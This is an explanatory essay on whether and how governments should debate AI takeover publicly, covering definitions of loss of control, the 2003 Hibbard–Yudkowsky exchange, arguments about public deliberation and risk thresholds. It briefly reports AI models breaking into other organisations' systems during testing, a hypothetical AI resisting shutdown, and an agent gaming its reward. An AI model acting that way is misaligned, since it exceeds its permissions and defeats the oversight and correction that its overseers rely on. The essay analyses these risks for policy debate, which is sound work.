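# Public debate on AI takeover, and what political leaders have said about it

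## What AI takeover means in politics, and what counts as public dialogue

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive power over humanity's future. Worry about it is about as old as the computer. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than ten years later another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. For decades the subject stayed mostly with novelists and a small circle of researchers. Heads of government, members of parliament and security chiefs now speak about it too, but they disagree about how much of the discussion should be public. Some think a government that takes the possibility seriously owes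 its citizens and their parliament an open discussion, while others would leave the matter to experts, companies and security officials.

### Loss of control, passive and active

Officials seldom use the word "takeover". Their nearest term is "loss of control", and the usual reference for it is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for the 30 countries that had attended a 2023 summit on AI safety. The report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots) operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the next edition's definition, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly (*International AI Safety Report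 2026*, 2026).

The European Union's threshold is lower. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On that wording, a single model that its developer can no longer reliably correct is enough, even if someone might regain control of it later.

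These definitions describe people losing control of a machine, whereas takeover concerns who holds power afterwards. The 2025 report compares loss of control with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. A government could therefore lose control of an AI system and suffer a nuisance, or even a disaster, while people remain in charge. People also commonly confuse takeover with the use of AI as a weapon. ABC News sorts doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving AI controls people and those where a rogue state or a criminal uses AI as a weapon. The second kind may kill a great many people, but it is not takeover if the weapon still obeys its owner.

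In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing AI systems. They hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or they come to trust the systems so much that checking seems pointless. Researchers have recorded many cases of automation bias, in which people rely complacently on the recommendations of simpler automated systems. Competition also encourages delegation, since a company or government that delegates less than its rivals may fall behind. A ministry that let software rank benefit claims, and stopped reading the files after a year or two, would have taken a small step towards passive loss of control, even though no machine had resisted it.

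Active loss of control means that AI systems undermine oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone might build or instruct a system to do this, out of malice or a belief that machines ought to succeed us. Most of the discussion, though, concerns misalignment, which is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of an imaginary system whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which would have a reason, without any malice, to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. The report cautions that this reasoning relies on the notion of an AI system's "goals", which researchers do not yet understand well or observe directly.

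The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that active loss of control requires a system to have the abilities needed to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Of these three, governments can probably influence the setting most. They can make rules about the access and permissions that AI systems receive in places such as power grids or financial markets.

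The two kinds of loss also differ as political subjects. People bring about passive loss through a series of choices to delegate, any of which could come before a parliament. Active loss sounds more like a threat to national security, and officials tend to introduce it that way. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, raised the possibility in his annual threat update that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood film plots. The House of Lords Library quoted the speech in a briefing for peers.

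The term "loss of control" is still used loosely. The 2026 report sets passive loss aside in a footnote, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both kinds. Two ministers who say they are working on loss of control may therefore mean different things. In work commissioned by the British government, the research organisation RAND recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on one clear definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

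Press reports also use the phrase "going rogue" for an AI agent that acts beyond its task. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems during testing, although some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails. The models overstepped their instructions, which is evidence about behaviour that could contribute to active loss of control, but the incidents fall well short of a system that nobody can bring back under control.

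### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of mental tasks. Forecasters have had to define AGI more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

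Superintelligence matters to the takeover argument because a system that plans better than its overseers might also defeat their countermeasures. Some scenarios don't require it, because people can also stop overseeing ordinary software. A politician who dismisses superintelligence as fantasy has therefore answered, at most, the worry about active loss of control.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The fear is that each generation will speed up the development of the next. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that capabilities will then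 outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that work, but did not ask for an immediate halt. Timing is difficult for parliaments because a bill or a public inquiry can take a year or more, while each new generation of models might take much less.

Expert opinion on all this varies widely. Some researchers in the 2026 report call loss of control implausible, while others think even human extinction is plausible. The October 2026 review of the evidence found loss of control weakly plausible and still recommended continued monitoring. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.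 These estimates count deaths, so they would miss a bloodless takeover. The same institute's panel expects AGI around 2050 if it comes this century, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 of a much nearer danger, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards.

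### Speaking, deliberating and deciding

Calls for a public debate on AI takeover run together at least three questions, and the answers can differ.

- **Should governments speak openly about takeover?** Saying yes commits them to candour and to little else. They would tell the public what their own testers and security services think, including what they do not know. McCallum went some way towards this in 2025 without inviting anyone to reply.
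- **Should citizens deliberate on it?** This needs more than an audience. People need time, evidence, a chance to question experts who disagree with one another, and somewhere to send their conclusions. Ministers can give speeches for years and never arrange any of it.
- **Should citizens or their representatives decide what is done?** Here the issue is authority over a law, a treaty or a moratorium, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to an activity, usually until stated conditions are met. A legislature can decide without any wider deliberation, and often does. A group of citizens can also deliberate for months and decide nothing.

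Distinguishing leaders' statements from public deliberation and decision-making makes much of the dispute easier to follow. If citizens lack the technical knowledge to choose between safety rules, that counts against letting them decide, but it gives ministers no reason to keep quiet. The fear of causing panic applies much more to a prime minister's televised remarks than to a citizens' assembly where a hundred people study the evidence over several weekends. Supporters of openness are also mistaken when they treat a leader's speech as proof that the public has had its say.

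### The forms of public dialogue

Public dialogue is any process in which a government raises a question in public and invites citizens or their representatives to respond. Such a process may inform people, advise the government, or authorise a course of action.

| Form | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's statement | Informs. It puts the subject on the agenda and shows what the government believes. | It gathers no advice and changes no law. |
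| Parliamentary debate | Informs and advises. Ministers have to answer on the record. A vote on a bill or a budget authorises. | Without such a vote it binds nobody. Citizens take part only through their members. |
| Written consultation | Advises. Anyone may send evidence or objections. | It does not bind ministers, and because respondents select themselves, the replies do not measure public opinion. |
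| Citizens' assembly | Advises. It shows what a broadly representative group of residents, whom organisers pick by lot, recommends after hearing evidence. | It informs few people directly and makes no law. |
| Referendum | Authorises, with the whole electorate voting. | Voters cannot amend the proposal, and in some countries the result binds the government only politically. |

A leader's statement is a borderline case of public dialogue because it raises the question but needs someone else to respond. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, responded to McCallum's speech by basing a question to the government on it for a short debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. A minister must reply in such debates, but there is no vote, so they only inform and advise.

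How much the public can influence policy through a written consultation depends heavily on when it happens. Early on, a government may still be choosing between options; later, it may want comments only on the details of a bill. A consultation may also not happen at all. Feryal Clark, then Britain's minister for AI, said in March 2025 that the government would consult the public on its proposals for AI legislation "in due course", and the House of Lords Library found that no such legislation had appeared by the time it briefed peers for the January debate.

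Citizens' assemblies, some of which have already dealt with AI, have the most effect when a body with legal power has agreed beforehand to consider their recommendations. Ireland combined an assembly with a parliamentary committee and a referendum on abortion. The assembly recommended changing the constitution in 2017, the committee examined the recommendation, and voters, who alone could amend the constitution, approved the change in May 2018.

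A parliament or an electorate can authorise only what its own state is able to do. That is enough to change a national constitution, but most states have no frontier AI company within their borders to regulate. *Pacing the Frontier* describes both companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A referendum in a small country could authorise its diplomats to seek a moratorium, or ban certain systems at home, but it could not stop a training run in California. Unless other governments join in, public dialogue on takeover in such countries may do little more than inform and advise.

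Opinion polls fall outside the definition. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, and a view on the speed of AI is not a view on takeover. The respondents also didn't hear evidence, question anyone or get an answer from their government. Wording matters in surveys of experts too. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", instead of asking them for the probability of extinction. The centre concluded from their replies that existential threat was not what concerned them.

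## The arguments for and against putting AI takeover to the public

In May 2003, when few politicians took any interest in the future of AI, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on internet mailing lists about whether the public should have a say in it. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that had written guidelines for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would remain good for people even after it had far surpassed them. The two men's messages contain early versions of many arguments that philosophers and politicians still use.

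### Hibbard and Yudkowsky, May 2003

SIAI had predicted that Congress would adopt unworkable rules if anyone pressed it to regulate AI. It expected the most advanced projects to employ the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle safety well. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. He expected rich corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines and build them to pursue profit or political and military power. Researchers' good intentions would not help much, because an organisation could hire the researchers, buy their ideas or seize their work. He argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments and an agency that monitored AI development, could force the owners to build machines that protected everyone's interests.

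Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, but someone might do it by accident because nobody yet knew how to give a machine any set of values reliably. Until somebody did, he wrote, people who quarrelled over which values to install were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected them all. One was that AI systems would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, with no sudden leap by the first system to start improving itself. Another was that a government official could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard's political approach also required choices that officials could understand and on which society's interests conflicted with the developers'. "Otherwise there's nothing worth voting on," Yudkowsky wrote. His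 objection therefore depended on a forecast about the technology, and he granted that programs incapable of rapid self-improvement might be a matter for ordinary politics.

Later that month Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said none of them had managed it so far. On 29 May 2003 Hibbard offered a draft rule. It would require any learning machine that could perform at least N operations a second to start with human happiness as the only thing its training rewarded. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10<sup>15</sup>. Experts in human behaviour would teach an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

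Hibbard gave more thought to enforcement. Under his strict version, only a government project like the wartime Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under a looser version, outside projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design teams. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. He admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. He also thought consent mattered for its own sake, and argued that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe outcome for it should also involve it in the decision.

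Yudkowsky argued against the clause about happiness. He said a machine that learned to produce the outward signs of happiness could satisfy the rule by drugging people or replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and nobody would notice the flaw until the machine was strong enough to act on it. In a passage Hibbard quoted in his message of 30 May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that "Democracy has known bugs." He also thought Congress was incapable of understanding how little it knew. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, food and friends. He added that readers would have to decide for themselves whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

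Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the technical point. Learning systems often satisfy the letter of a reward but miss its purpose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. The fixed threshold would also have become outdated, since one high-end AI chip now performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. But most of Hibbard's enforcement scheme did not depend on a theory of happiness.

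### Yudkowsky's turn to public appeals

Twenty years later, Yudkowsky himself was appealing to the public. In March 2023 he published an essay in *Time* magazine calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training large AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use for training, and a record of where every advanced chip went. He also wanted states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre if an international agreement failed to stop it. His institute, by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for a treaty.

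Part of the reason was that the abilities of AI systems were far ahead of research into making them do what their developers intend, and the institute no longer expected that research to succeed in time. Yudkowsky had also spent two decades trying to persuade people inside the industry, with little success. In the *Time* essay he reported that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause extinction, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it, which he found saner than anything he had heard from insiders.

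He now wanted a different kind of rule, but he still did not share Hibbard's opinion of voters. A rule about how to build a safe AI requires officials who can recognise one, and in 2003 he thought nobody could write such a rule, let alone Congress. A halt requires officials only to find and count chips. His 2023 proposals look much like the enforcement half of Hibbard's draft, without the clause about happiness. They also give the public a smaller role. Citizens press their governments to stop, and nobody asks them what values a superintelligence should have, so he can appeal to them even if he thinks they are poor judges of AI design.

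### The argument from exposure

Supporters of giving the public a say often argue that nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without giving them some say in the matter. Since building ever more capable AI exposes everyone alive to a risk of takeover, they conclude that everyone should have some say. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), Cremer and Kemp (2021) write that choosing which risks to take "must be a democratic endeavour".

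The first premise is plausible only when the risk is large or the harm unusual. Societies let people impose small risks on one another under general laws. For example, airliners fly over people who never agreed to it, and governments don't hold yearly polls of people who live near motorways.

People who bear a risk may not be entitled to a say in it, because they might have a claim to something else instead. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume for the sake of analysis that superintelligence is coming this century, and ask how that should change policy, whatever one's politics. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the risk, fairness requires that she also share the benefits. This is an argument for compensation, which a government could provide without consulting her.

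Compensation may be enough for most industrial risks, but it is a poor substitute when people could lose the power to object. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used. On this view, a perfectly kind superintelligent ruler would still dominate its subjects, because they would keep their share of the benefits only as long as the ruler let them. The argument from exposure therefore applies more strongly to takeover than to an AI accident that killed many people but left governments in place.

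### The judgment of diverse groups

Cremer and Kemp also argue that involving a wider public would improve decisions about existential risk. They say that the people who now study it are fairly uniform, with analytic philosophers prominent at the top, and that a diverse group solves hard problems more accurately than a uniform group of more able people. They rely on research by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, and on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who extended it to democracies.

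The first premise holds only under certain conditions. In Hong and Page's model, everyone searching for the best answer to a problem scores the possible answers in the same way. But voters disagree about how good a future would be in which machines cure most diseases and also make most of the decisions. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that their theorem is close to trivial and does not support the large social claims people base on it.

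A simpler result of Page's shows when diversity helps with estimates. For any set of numerical guesses,

*squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses.*

Suppose the true chance of an outcome is 10%, and three people guess 2%, 8% and 26%. In squared percentage points, their errors average 108 and the variance of their guesses is 104, so their average guess of 12% has a squared error of only 4. If they instead guess 30%, 32% and 34%, their squared errors average about 487 and the variance is less than 3. The average guess is then hardly better than the individual ones, because they are all wrong in the same direction. Citizens who had all formed their ideas of AI from the same films, or the same few chief executives, would resemble the second group, and so would experts who had all trained in the same place. An organiser can reduce this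 risk by choosing members and witnesses who disagree, but nobody can check the result because the true chance of takeover is unknown.

Cremer and Kemp make a more modest claim, that democracy can restrain extreme measures, and these doubts weaken it less. They think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a magnificent distant future, a sacrifice that some calculations in the field could support. They add that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war. This is a reason to give the public a veto over what governments do about takeover, and it doesn't require voters to estimate anything.

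### Companies without an electorate

The next argument, an updated version of Hibbard's, is that some public body should have authority over the handful of companies that decide how fast to build the most capable AI systems. People who make such important decisions for everyone should answer to everyone, but these companies answer to their owners and investors. In a later paper, *Open Source AI*, Hibbard likened AI designers to elected officials and corporate managers. All of them act as agents for other people and may serve themselves instead, but the law does not recognise AI designers as humanity's agents, so they may feel no duty to represent it.

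Companies do answer to somebody, however. They are subject to courts, regulators and legislatures, and voters choose the legislators. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He objects that such participation

- rests on weak grounds, because no demand for legitimacy requires it;
- duplicates existing institutions;
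- takes so many resources that it leads to injustice;
- is morally short-sighted, and creates popular oversights of its own;
- is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

He would rather make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

Several of these points are persuasive about, say, the design of a hiring tool, but less so about takeover. A decision to build something that might end self-government looks much more like an exercise of political power than most product decisions do, so the demand for legitimacy is stronger. The duplication is also partial at best, because a country's institutions do not reach a developer abroad. And whether anyone should build superintelligence is a single question, which a legislature or an assembly could consider without reviewing every design decision. Himmelreich's preference for better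 administration still deserves weight, because a competent regulator with a clear mandate from parliament might do more about takeover than a dozen public meetings. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general. They sort eight common objections into "traps" that look plausible but rest on misconceptions, while allowing that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

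### The demand for "strong public buy-in"

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only once scientists widely agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Supporters included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By October 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 134,015 signatures.

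The second condition matters because the prohibition would remain until the public wanted a superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it would be safe. The unstated premise is that a change this large needs consent as well as safety. People who would rather not share the planet with a superior mind, however well behaved, will find that reasonable. Under the statement, developers would also need the public's approval to go ahead, so the public would not have to organise to stop them. That seems the right default for a step that people may be unable to reverse.

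The statement does not define buy-in, though, or name an electorate, procedure or majority. A company with popular products might win strong public buy-in through advertising, without any public deliberation. The institute's own poll of Americans, released on the same day, shows how unclear the idea is. Only 5% supported the present state of unregulated development, and 73% wanted robust regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the first figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which is a stronger claim than the poll supports. In the same poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Those respondents were leaving the decision at least partly to scientists, and might have been satisfied with the statement's first condition alone. The signatories also don't all interpret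 the statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

### What voters know

Opponents of a public decision often argue first that voters would decide badly, because a sound decision about takeover depends on technical facts that most voters don't know and have little reason to learn.

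The premises are true enough, but superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund named the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost discusses this fallacy along with Robert Dahl's case against "guardianship", or government by those with superior knowledge. Dahl thought it practically impossible to find guardians with enough knowledge and virtue, and saw no group that had shown the necessary competence. AI is unlikely to be an exception, because the experts disagree widely about takeover and many of the best informed have a salary or shares that depend on the answer.

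The question also calls for different kinds of judgment. Engineers are the right people to find out whether a given model can copy itself out of a laboratory, but they have no special authority on how much risk of losing control is worth accepting for faster medical progress, which is a matter of values. The revised version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the dominant approach to existential risk rests on values that most people do not share. If everything were left to specialists, the values of whoever answered the technical question would also decide, by accident, how much risk to accept.

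The objection is harder to answer when it concerns speed. Bostrom and colleagues expect technical understanding and quick, decisive action to be valuable during a transition to superintelligence, and public deliberation is slow. If a decision had to come within days, no assembly could help. This is a reason to hold the debate before a crisis begins, and to decide in advance who may act in an emergency and on what conditions.

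### Fear and small probabilities

Another objection to public debate is that people judge frightening risks badly. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid various chances of a loss. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The probability mattered much less when the outcome was vivid. Few outcomes are as vivid as an AI takeover, so on this view public debate would produce demands far out of proportion to the danger.

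The experiment is good evidence for the premise, but experts have a version of the same problem. Cremer and Kemp criticise calculations by academics in which the imagined future population is so large that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs saving a billion lives. The probability hardly matters in those calculations either.

Officials also panic, and they have more power than the public to act on it. According to Cremer and Kemp, disaster research has found that mass panic is largely a myth but that panic among elites is a real danger. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions saw more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. They also say that fear of nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Confining discussion of AI takeover to security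 services would not remove fear from the decision, and it may leave fewer people in a position to object.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, addressed this objection in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. It noted the opinion that public discussion "simply provokes objections" to things that do not really bother people, but answered that many people were bothered and ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how companies control them. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* likewise tells decision makers to find out what worries people, and why, alongside the technical analysis. An honest account of takeover risk would have to include the low estimates as well as the high ones that company insiders made public in September 2026.

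### Party conflict

Once parties compete over an issue, voters tend to take their opinions from the party they already support. Any policy on takeover would have to outlast several changes of government. Public debate might therefore destroy the agreement it was meant to build, as many people think happened with climate change in the United States.

There is some evidence on the other side, since the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. This evidence is limited, because people who agree on one sentence can still disagree about the bill that carries it out, including its costs, exemptions and inspectors. Later experiments on polarisation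 are a better guide than a list of signatories. Avoiding the debate also has a risk, because parties that first take up the subject after an accident will form their positions in very bad conditions.

### Openness and rivals

The security argument against open discussion of dangerous AI is that rivals learn from it how to build such AI or where a country's defences are weak. Open discussion may also reveal that a government is hesitating, and so encourage others to press ahead. Bostrom and colleagues explain that a race would be dangerous because developers trying to be first may cut safety research, refuse delays and skip control methods that slow a system down.

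Hibbard wanted to publish AI designs in full. He admitted that malicious or incompetent people might then build harmful systems, but thought well-meaning developers would outcompete them. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets. He argued that an elite with nuclear weapons has good reason not to use them, whereas an elite with a superintelligent AI could use it selfishly and grow stronger. This is a fair warning about secrecy but a weak defence of publishing everything, because one careless group might cause a disaster however many careful ones there were.

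A public debate on takeover requires much less openness than Hibbard proposed. A parliament does not need to see any code to discuss whether to permit superintelligence, what tests a developer must pass and who may order a shutdown. In nuclear policy, the obvious precedent, Cremer and Kemp say that American secrecy weakened democratic control of the military and was of doubtful use in stopping the spread of weapons. Governments have better reason to withhold specific details, such as a method of defeating a model's safeguards.

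The fear that public debate makes a country look hesitant is harder to dismiss. A country that openly debates a halt to AI development does show its rivals that it might stop. But it can hardly negotiate a joint halt without revealing this, and rivals who also fear losing control of AI might welcome it.

### Whether the claim is strong enough for the agenda

Some critics think the claim that AI could take over is too poorly supported to deserve parliaments' time. The usual argument for the claim starts from the fact that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Thorstad argues that this doesn't show such systems would seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, he points out, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He examines a leading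 informal argument and a well-known set of mathematical theorems, and finds that neither establishes that AI systems would seek that much power. He concludes that because governments have given the subject unprecedented attention, those who warn of takeover owe them a correspondingly strong argument.

His criticism identifies a real gap, but it does not fully support the policy conclusion because it concerns only systems that pursue power. Passive loss of control could happen without such systems. Some of his evidence is also weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours for research, and it refused on moral grounds. That answer shows that the model can identify the right reply, but it is less reliable evidence of how an agent would act with real access to other people's computers. The break-ins that OpenAI and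 Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are a reason for caution.

A subject needs less evidence to merit discussion than to justify a law. A committee or an assembly should hear evidence such as Thorstad's paper. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers rank speculative dangers such as AI above better-documented ones such as climate change. They similarly propose that a wider group judge between these dangers.

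A parliament that spends a week on AI takeover cannot spend that week on something else. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. In their version, the talk distracts by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turning companies and politicians towards the future. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and suggest that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but the criticism is sound. It does not settle whether such talk distracts people, which researchers have since tested in experiments.

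### Takeover and a regulator's risk limit

British safety regulation provides one way to judge how probable takeover would have to be before a government should treat it as serious. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable if the people responsible reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable, or broadly acceptable. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the highest tolerable chance of death is 1 in 10,000 a year.

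To compare a longer-term estimate with this limit, one has to turn it into a yearly figure. If the chance of death over *T* years is *P*, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is

*p = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/T</sup>.*

A 10% chance over ten years gives 1 − 0.9<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.05% a year.

| Chance of death over ten years | Chance per year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
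| 10% | 1.05% | about 105 |
| 1% | 0.10% | about 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | about 1 |

If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, its developers exceed the limit for an ordinary factory, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, by a factor of about a hundred. A 0.1% chance would be right at the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Spread over 74 years, the 2% estimate gives an average person a yearly risk of death of between 0.3 and 2.7 in 10,000, depending on whether a tenth of humanity dies or all of it. The 10% estimate gives between 1.4 and 14 in 10,000, which is over the limit even at the smallest death toll.

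The objection is that such limits were made for measured hazards. Engineers know how often valves stick and pipes crack, and can use those rates to estimate the risk for a whole plant. No such record exists for AI takeover, so the 10% is a judgment, and putting it through a formula makes it look more precise than it is. Cremer and Kemp make this complaint about estimates of existential risk in general, since lay readers tend to take a number as a sign of scientific credibility. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, examines how companies use the limits, and its title suggests that they cause trouble even in industry.

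The objection defeats any claim that AI development has broken a British safety limit, but it is weaker against using the comparison to test somebody's beliefs. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that the three bands are meant to apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk, so a lack of data does not put a hazard outside the framework. Anyone confident that AI falls below the limit must also be confident that its chance of killing a given person over the next ten years is less than 1 in 1,000, and there are no records to support that either. The same argument could be made about an invented danger, so some test of plausibility has to come first, as Cremer and Kemp recommend.

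The limit also covers only deaths, as the forecasts do, so it would miss a takeover that killed no one. And it leaves the decision to a regulator, HSE, which does not hold a public vote when a plant is too dangerous to run. A high risk estimate is a reason for a government to act and to explain itself, but it does not settle whether citizens should decide.

### Who would be entitled to vote

Putting takeover to citizens raises the question of which citizens should decide, which political theorists call the boundary problem. The argument from exposure implies that everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it. For takeover, that means everyone on Earth. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and Britain less than 1%, so a national vote in either country would leave out nearly all of those at risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said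 that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that his organisation had done so, but its poll surveyed only Americans.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Many theorists therefore prefer a narrower principle, under which only people whom a decision-making body can coerce have a claim to a share in its decisions. For most policies, this limits the electorate to one country. It would limit the electorate less for decisions that risk an AI takeover, because AI systems would then hold power over everybody, wherever they lived and whoever had permitted the work. Rost notes that some researchers already regard developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition.

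No existing institution could obtain that consent. Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies in which citizens of the world deliberate on the futures they prefer, but these could not bind a company or a state. A treaty would bind the states that joined it, but it would represent people through their governments, many of them unelected.

A national vote to stop building superintelligence would affect people in other countries, as a vote to proceed would. Stopping may seem easier to justify because it imposes no risk of takeover on them. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might bring great advances in health and lifespan, and that people who care about their own survival, or their family's, may want it soon enough to benefit. If one rich country voted to delay it by twenty years, that vote would also affect the medicine available to people in other countries, who would have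 no say in the decision.

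## Earlier government dialogues on feared technologies: gene splicing, GM crops and nanotechnology

Governments consulted the public about other feared technologies long before a parliament discussed AI takeover. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether gene splicing was safe enough to allow near their homes. In 2003 the British government held a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. The same year, the US Congress passed a law that ordered public discussions of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The law also mentioned AI more capable than people. In all three cases, some people feared grave harm, while others, including many experts, thought the fears were exaggerated.

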